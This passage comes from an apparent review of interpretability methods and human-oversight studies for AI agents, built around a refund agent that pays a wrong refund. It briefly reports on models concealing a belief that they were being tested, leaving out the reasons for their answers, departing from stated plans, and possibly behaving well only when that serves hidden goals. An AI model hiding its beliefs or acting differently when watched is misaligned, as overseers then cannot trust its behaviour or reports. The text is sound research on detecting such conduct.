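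A year later the group could mostly do without probes. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), they inspected all 96 channels of the network's memory and found that 59 represent future paths. A channel is one of the 32 numbers in a layer, taken across the whole board. The researchers then erased what the channels carried over from the previous step, so that the network had to rebuild them from the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 58 per cent, and erasing the other 37 lowered it by 11 per cent. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels lowered it by 41 per cent, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference.

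The weights between these channels show how the plan forms. Some extend a path by one square at a time from a box or a target. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which travel back along the path and erase it. Where two directions are active for the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains. When the researchers removed the connections that cause this suppression, both routes stayed active. Based on this account, they also strengthened the path-extending weights by a factor of 1.4, which let a network trained on 10 × 10 boards solve a 40 × 40 level.

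Editing the path channels redirected the agent's own movements 53 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for the earlier probe. The probe predicted well because it also put weight on channels that merely correlated with the plan, but this made it a poor guide to what the network was using.

### Why Sokoban was a good place to look

The network has only 1.29 million parameters and learned a single task. Its memory is laid out like the board, so the researchers knew where to look for a plan involving a particular square. The whole board is visible and every move has a predictable effect, so a plan can stay valid for dozens of steps. There are four possible moves. Researchers can get labels for the probes from the rest of each game, and they can design a level with exactly two routes.

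The Sokoban network keeps its plan internally from one move to the next, which matters most for a comparison with language-model agents. The refund agent's plan, if it has one, has to last through 34 steps of text, tool results and customer replies. The Sokoban explanation also applies to every level, because it comes from the network's weights. Taufeeque and colleagues contrast this with attribution graphs for language models, each of which holds only for the prompt it was made from. The refund agent's prompt changes at every step, so each step would need its own graph.

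### Beliefs and plans in a language model

The nearest equivalent for a language model also uses a small grid. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, walk to a goal through mazes written as text. A small neural network predicted what was in each square from the activations just before the model began to reason. It was right about 70 per cent of the time or slightly more, and usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions. A linear probe was right only 39 per cent of the time on 11 × 11 grids, so the model stores this map in a less accessible form than the Sokoban network does.

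The decoded maps offer a new kind of explanation for a mistake. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right in the maze the probe decoded, so the agent may have been heading sensibly for a goal whose position it had slightly wrong. But the decoded maps fitted about 82 per cent of the agent's moves overall, compared with about 87 per cent for the real maze, and a faulty map will make some bad moves look good by chance.

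Plans were much harder to read than in Sokoban. A decoder predicted the agent's next move correctly 42 per cent of the time before the agent reasoned and 66 per cent afterwards. It got all of the first five moves right in only 7 per cent of cases, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing. Changing the agent's choice by editing its activations was harder still. The researchers replaced activations with those from a maze where the agent or the goal had been moved. Replacing them in one layer, at the tokens where the probes had worked, had no effect on the choice. The edit had an effect only when it covered all layers at once, and only at the tokens that described the maze or the token just before the answer.

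In *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), linear probes could also estimate how far a model had got through its reasoning, but they did considerably worse when the reasoning was long. This suggests they may do poorly on runs of hundreds of steps, where an estimate of progress would be most useful.

### A web agent that invents buttons

Websites are less orderly than mazes. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) applied the standard interpretability tools to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small model, as it worked on live websites. At each step, the agent received a list of the actions available on the page. In 33 per cent of 2,071 actions, it chose something that wasn't on the list, often a search box that the site didn't have.

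A linear probe could see this coming. Before the model had written a single token, the probe ranked an invented action as riskier than a valid one 80 per cent of the time. Pushing the activations along a probe's direction corrected 85 per cent of the invented actions and spoiled 7 per cent of the valid ones. In 1,000 actions, that would leave about 95 inventions instead of 326. (A corrected action is one that exists on the page, which doesn't make it the right one for the task.)

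This repair is useful, but it doesn't explain why the agent invents buttons. When the researchers presented the same actions as a numbered list instead of in JSON, a common data format, the probe became much less accurate and the push much less effective, so the direction had captured something about the format as well as the mistake. Adjusting the parts of the network that seemed most responsible fixed at most 9 per cent of cases. An off-the-shelf sparse autoencoder, trained on ordinary text, mostly produced features with no visible connection to the problem.

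The agent's history also interfered with a test in which Aghzal and colleagues scrambled the action list to see whether the model relied on it. In half of the valid steps, the agent had already used the same page element, and it recovered the element from its record of past actions. Circuit methods need two inputs that differ in one respect, which a live website rarely provides. The researchers tried to create such pairs by deleting the action the agent had chosen, but only 38 per cent of these deletions led to an invented action, and the two runs diverged after one step.

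Habits may be easier to explain than whole runs. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) uses sparse autoencoder features to study why agents call tools too readily, and *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) traces a small model's tool use to one feature, found by comparing its activations with another model's. If the refund agent always opens the first search result, the same internal cause may produce that choice in every run, and an analyst could study thousands of instances of it.

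### Describing activations in words

A probe can only test for a concept that someone chose in advance. *Activation Oracles* (2025) introduced a more flexible tool, a language model trained to answer any question about another model's activations. An analyst could ask it whether the refund agent considered the document out of date. However, *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) explains that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that. The analyst would then get the oracle's judgment of the document's date instead of the agent's. A negative answer is also unreliable, because fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts, as *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes.

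Natural language autoencoders need no question at all. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training minimises the error

$$\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2,$$

where $V$ writes the description and $R$ rebuilds the activation. The rebuilt versions capture 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the originals.

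The researchers have already used the method to find the cause of an odd behaviour. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model kept representing the user as a non-native English speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies. They also used descriptions to change the model's output. When they replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description for the carrot couplet and altered the activation to match, the rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

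The descriptions can contain false claims, such as naming a king when the text mentions only the dynasty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right and that claims repeated over neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. For the refund agent, repeated references to an old policy would be worth following up, but a single mention of a particular date would not.

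Each description still covers one token. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested a version that reads 12 neighbouring activations at once. Its descriptions copied an average of 11 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with about 3 for the standard version. The copying didn't clearly harm its scores, but a description that quotes the transcript adds little for someone who already has it.

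### ReCast and the activations of a reader

ReCast, by Jin and colleagues, performed best in the comparison of methods for finding a failed run's decisive step. It also uses activations, but takes them from a model that reads the finished transcript (Qwen3.5-27B), not from the agent. It therefore tests whether a mistake stands out in the reading model's activations, and can't show what the agent's activations represented during the run.

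In their raw form, the reader's activations hardly mark the mistake. Jin and colleagues measured how similar the decisive step was to the step before it, on a scale where 1 means that the two vectors point the same way. They also calculated a silhouette score for each step,

$$\frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)},$$

where $a$ is its average distance from steps of its own kind (decisive or not) and $b$ its average distance from steps of the other kind. An average near 0 means that the two kinds overlap, and 1 would be perfect separation. The results for the Who&When benchmark were:

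| Representation of a step | Similarity to previous step: automatic / hand-designed teams | Silhouette score: automatic / hand-designed teams |
|---|---|---|
| Text embedding, with no use of the reader | 0.83 / 0.52 | 0.03 / 0.10 |
| Reader's last layer, averaged over the step | 0.90 / 0.77 | −0.04 / 0.05 |
| Reader's last layer, final token | 0.80 / 0.70 | −0.01 / 0.17 |
| ReCast | 0.41 / 0.42 | 0.29 / 0.59 |

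ReCast uses training to improve the separation between decisive and ordinary steps. It selects the layers in which decisive steps differ most consistently from others, and adds a measure of how far each step departs from the average step of a successful run. It then makes two slightly altered copies of each decisive step and trains a small network to rank the decisive step first and to place the copies close together and far from ordinary steps. Without training on these distances, accuracy on Who&When falls from 42 to 38 per cent, or about seven runs out of 182.

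The hand-designed team's runs are better separated, with a higher silhouette score, but ReCast finds their decisive step less often, partly because they have more steps to choose from. Most of the training labels also came from votes among three language models that had read the transcripts, so ReCast has partly learned what such models label as a mistake.

### Is it better to look inside or to experiment?

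Some researchers regard a model's internals as the only real check on what an agent says about itself, because its written reasoning can leave out what drove a decision. Arghal and colleagues point out that behaviour can also mislead, since a system with the wrong goals might behave well whenever that served those goals, and an agent can fail while acting sensibly on a false belief. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, natural language autoencoders picked up cases where the model appeared to believe it was being tested but didn't say so. This is hard to detect with a behavioural test, because the belief may change how the model behaves during the test.

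Experiments with planted hints showed that models left out the reason for their answers without looking at any activations, so activations are not the only way to detect such omissions. They can, however, suggest a hypothesis that nobody had thought to test. Evidence from activations also needs support from other sources, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their own case studies with altered prompts, training data and other methods.

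Some researchers favour behavioural experiments for long runs because mechanistic methods explain too small a unit. Chaduvula and colleagues observe that these methods still explain a single inference step, and they propose explaining agents from the record of the whole run. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used both activations and run records to study agents in training, and reports that written summaries of the runs revealed changes of strategy that were hard to detect from activations. Replay also measures a step's effect on the final result, including effects that pass through tools, files and other people.

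For the retailer's main question, how step 5 led to the wrong refund at step 40, the case for behavioural methods is stronger. No work on activations has yet followed a cause through that many steps of a tool-using agent, and the Sokoban results depended on conditions that don't hold in customer service. The question about the date is better suited to studying activations, because it concerns a single moment. Once a replay has pointed to step 5, an analyst has a few hundred tokens to examine instead of 20,000, and can recompute their activations from the saved text without restoring any database. Recomputing them requires the model's weights, however, and a retailer that rents its model through an online service doesn't have those and can only run behavioural experiments.

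## Do explanations of agents help the people who use them?

A correct explanation is of little use to the retailer if its clerks can't act on it. Researchers have to check this by giving people explanations and measuring what they do next. The usual test for a classifier is whether people accept its correct outputs and reject its wrong ones. For example, a clerk who reads an explanation of a fraud flag should agree with the flag if the request is fraudulent and overrule it otherwise.

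This test is less informative for the refund agent. A clerk may reject the €10 refund because they know the current rate, without knowing where the run went wrong. Another clerk may accept a correct refund without realising that the agent opens whichever policy document comes first, and so will not expect the next wrong payment. People who work with an agent need to know what it will do in other situations and when to stop it.

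### Measuring what people can do

Researchers can test this kind of understanding in several ways:

| Test | Example with the refund agent | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next action | Say what the agent will do after opening the policy document | The answer may be obvious without an explanation |
| Choose the better of two agents | Pick the agent that should handle next month's claims | People may choose correctly without knowing why that agent is better |
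| Find a fault | Name the outdated document as the cause of the wrong refund | People may need facts that the explanation leaves out |
| Decide when to step in | Stop the run before a wrong payment | Stopping every run would catch every error, so unnecessary stops must count too |

*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) compares tests of this kind and argues that researchers should use them more. It acknowledges that people's ability to predict an agent's next action is weak evidence that they understand a run of hundreds of steps. Asking them to predict the agent's next sub-goal would be more informative, but researchers have no agreed way to identify an agent's sub-goals. Some tests also restrict what an explanation may contain, because an explanation that names the next action gives away the answer.

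Many studies ask people how satisfied they are with an explanation or how well they think they understand the agent. Gyevnar and Towers object that the answers are opinions, which may depend on how the questions are worded and who answers them. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) found only a weak correlation between satisfaction and test scores. People were also satisfied with placebic explanations, which sound like explanations but contain no useful information. An example would be telling a clerk that the agent paid €10 because it had worked out a refund of €10.

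An explanation that users like can still do harm. Milani and colleagues warn that plausible but invalid explanations may make people trust an agent more without good reason. A clerk who trusts the refund agent more will probably check fewer of its payments.

### Early studies with game-playing agents

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) had 124 people with no AI training watch an agent play a simple strategy game. At each of 14 points, the agent had to attack one of four parts of the map. Participants predicted its choice and then saw what it did. Some also saw saliency maps, some saw bars showing how much reward of each kind the agent expected, some saw both and some saw neither. At the end, everyone described how the agent made its decisions.

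People who saw both explanations described the agent significantly better than people who saw neither. The reward bars also revealed a fault. The agent predicted that it would lose points for harming its own side even when it attacked enemies, because it had sometimes acted at random during training. Only eight participants pointed this out, and all of them had seen the bars.

The explanations didn't consistently help people predict the agent's choices. Accuracy varied widely between the 14 points and didn't improve during the session. At three points, people with both explanations did worst and people with neither did best. Some of those with both tried to consider everything they had seen, when a simple rule such as "it attacks the weakest enemy" would have given the right answer. The group with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups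 combined.

Causal explanations had a clearer effect on predictions. Madumal and colleagues had 120 people watch clips of their StarCraft II agent. Three of the four groups could ask why it had or hadn't taken an action. The participants then predicted its next action in eight new clips, earning 2 points for a right answer and 1 for "I don't know":

| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
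| Start and end of the causal chain | 10.90 |
| More detailed causal chain | 10.20 |
| Relevant variables only | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

People without explanations scored little better than 8, the score for always answering "I don't know". Counting only right answers, the group with the short causal explanations was correct 68 per cent of the time and the group without explanations 53 per cent. The detailed version was not significantly better than no explanation.

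Participants rated the short causal explanations as more complete and satisfying than the lists of relevant variables. Their ratings of how well they understood the agent did not differ significantly between the two, even though their predictions did. Their trust in the agent didn't differ significantly either.

Huber, Weitz and colleagues, in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, tested whether it matters which moments of an agent's play people see. They trained three Pac-Man agents with different rewards and showed 133 people five short clips of each. They chose the clips either at random or with a version of HIGHLIGHTS, which picks moments where the choice of action matters most. Half the participants also saw saliency maps. Everyone then chose which of two agents should play on their behalf, with a bonus for picking the better one.

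With random clips, people chose correctly 54 per cent of the time, hardly better than guessing. With HIGHLIGHTS clips they reached 70 per cent, consistent with Amir and Amir's earlier finding that such clips help people recognise the better agent. Adding saliency maps raised accuracy to 65 per cent with random clips and 71 per cent with HIGHLIGHTS clips, but neither increase was statistically significant.

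Most participants didn't mention the saliency maps when they justified their answers. One participant couldn't tell whether it was better for an agent to look around the whole board or focus on a small area. Huber and colleagues suggest that the maps are easier to use with image classifiers, where people only need to recognise the highlighted object. With an agent, they also have to work out how that object affects its later behaviour. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* therefore replaced the maps with decomposed rewards, which come directly from the values the agent uses to choose its actions.

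Researchers who test explanations of single decisions also have to choose which decisions to explain. Huber and colleagues think this choice may have substantially affected what people learned in studies such as Anderson's and Madumal's. For the refund agent, a rough explanation of step 5 would probably help the retailer more than an excellent explanation of step 40.

These studies are early evidence from small agents. The agents chose between at most nine actions, and participants could understand the situation by looking at a screen. A clerk would have to read several pages of text to see the information the refund agent had at step 40.

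### Showing people the choices an agent made unasked

Instructions to a language-model agent usually leave many choices open, and the agent often makes them without asking. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) shows how much can depend on these choices by comparing 4,392 statistical analyses that AI agents ran on the same data to answer one question about immigration and welfare. All of the analyses had passed a methodological review, but their results varied widely. Someone who saw only one analysis could not tell from it how much the others differed.

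Pu, Cai and colleagues from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto built and tested Sidecar, a panel beside the agent's chat, to make such choices visible (*Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, 2026). While the agent works, Sidecar lists decisions that the user's instructions didn't cover, such as the formula for how many dishes a party needs. It also suggests ideas and answers questions about the run, but can't change the agent's work.

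Sixteen employees of a technology company used agents to make short videos or small web tools, once with Sidecar and once without. With Sidecar, they spent 13 per cent of their waiting time away from the agent's browser tab, compared with 35 per cent without it. They also reported considering more alternatives, and six discovered an unwanted decision while the agent was still working. But their median rating of mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5 on a seven-point scale.

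Some of this effort went into suggestions that people didn't need. Participants opened only 45 of the 112 suggestions Sidecar offered. One designer had no use for a decision about an algorithm and wanted to know where the agent got its fonts and spacing instead. Another participant was comfortable thinking one step ahead, but new suggestions arrived while they were still following up the previous one.

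The comparison doesn't show how much the list of decisions contributed, because the participants without Sidecar also lacked the second chat. Pu and colleagues also didn't measure whether people deferred less to the agent or produced better work. Each task lasted only about 15 minutes, and five participants said novelty had affected their engagement.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) measured deference directly in *Agentic Path Maps*. In their example, a teacher asks an agent for the price of a school trip to an aquarium. The agent assumes all the pupils live in the state and returns the residents' price. The teacher checks the price against the website and finds nothing wrong, because the mistake is in the assumption. A path map would show the other options and the price each leads to.

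The University of Washington researchers tested the idea on 48 people who knew some statistics. Participants estimated the answer to a research question, such as whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs. They then looked at AI-generated results and estimated again. For one question they saw a single analysis with an extreme result, and for another they saw three or nine analyses with a range of results. The measure of deference was the weight of advice:

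$$\frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{result shown} - \text{first estimate}}.$$

The weight a person gives a result ranges from 0 if they ignore it to 1 if they adopt it completely. Someone who first guesses 2, sees a result of 10 and changes their answer to 8 has a weight of 0.75. When participants saw several analyses, they gave an extreme result 0.28 less weight on average (interval 0.15 to 0.41). This is a standardised effect of −0.63, which is large for a study of this kind. Their final estimates were also closer to the median of all the analyses.

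Participants spent 138 seconds longer looking at several analyses than at one. On a nine-point scale, they rated the task as 0.67 points more complex and the presentation as 0.41 points harder to deal with. Nine analyses may have reduced deference slightly more than three, but the difference was too uncertain to be sure.

People rarely came up with alternatives on their own. When the researchers asked participants what they would try next, only six of the 48 named a specific variable or statistical model the agent could have used instead. A clerk who sees only the refund agent's final answer may be no more likely to ask whether another version of the policy exists.

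The size of the effect depends partly on the comparison. The single analysis always had an extreme result, so showing alternatives could improve people's estimates a lot. Human experts also designed the analyses, and an agent might be worse at listing its own alternatives. The study's questions had no single right answer, whereas a refund does. A clerk who sees both €10 and €20 might also hesitate over a correct payment, and the study didn't test for that.

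### Checking a finished run

Earlier experiments were less encouraging. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that uses websites. In the first, participants found the agent's record of its steps long and repetitive, and they missed small errors that changed the result. When the task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, 10 of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer, even with a person supervising the agent.

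The researchers then compared three kinds of summary. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a summary based on the task's requirements. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart of the refund run would have the same weakness, because the procedure looks sensible.

The last study tested a purpose-built interface that lists the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. It helped people find errors faster, by 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy hardly improved (0.18). When they missed an error, they were also more confident that the agent was right, by 0.85 standard deviations. With 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate improvement in accuracy. The extra confidence is still worrying, since a clerk who feels sure about a wrong refund is less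 likely to ask a colleague.

This interface and the path maps both show assumptions, but a path map also shows how the result would change under a different assumption. That may be why the maps reduced deference, but the tasks and measures differed too much to be sure.

### What to show when nobody can read everything

At 500 tokens per step, a 40-step run contains about 15,000 words and takes roughly an hour to read. A 400-step run takes more than ten hours. In ten minutes, a clerk could read about six steps. Six steps picked at random would include step 5 in 15 per cent of 40-step runs and 1.5 per cent of 400-step runs, and the clerk would still have to recognise that the document was out of date.

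People who use agents at work already take shortcuts when overseeing them. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), 17 developers said in interviews that they spot-checked their agents' work and relied on rules of thumb. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which combines interviews with a survey of 115 software practitioners, found that people decided what to let an agent do based on factors such as risk and familiarity, often only partly understanding what it was about to do.

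Oota and colleagues found that agents often depart from their plans, so reading a plan is an unreliable shortcut for predicting what an agent will do. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reports that experienced developers treat these plans as faithful guides to the agent's behavior.

A clerk with little time should probably see the proposed result first, then the choices the agent made on its own that could change that result. For the refund, the screen might show that the agent is about to pay €10 under a policy that sets the rate at 10 per cent, and that a newer policy would make the refund €20. The clerk could judge this in seconds. Choices that affect the payment should come before choices about the wording of an email, and the clerk should see them before the agent does anything irreversible.

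Users should still be able to open the steps behind each choice easily. Some participants in the path-map study asked for a simpler overview with details on demand, and participants in the earlier experiments felt lost when a summary was not connected to the agent's process.

Such a screen can only show alternatives that the software has found. If the search at step 4 didn't return the current policy, the screen couldn't offer €20 as an option. It could still show the date of the document the agent used, and a clerk who knew that the policy had changed could then tell that the document was out of date.

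The retailer also has to decide which claims to check. If a check took 138 seconds, the extra time people spent on the path maps, it would cost about 77 cents for a clerk who earns €20 an hour. If 30 per cent of refunds are wrong by €10, errors cost an average of €3 per claim, and checking every claim covers its cost if clerks catch just over a quarter of the errors. If only 1 per cent are wrong, errors cost an average of 10 cents per claim, so checking every claim would cost more than it could save. The retailer would then do better to check only large refunds, or claims where a different choice would change the refund substantially.
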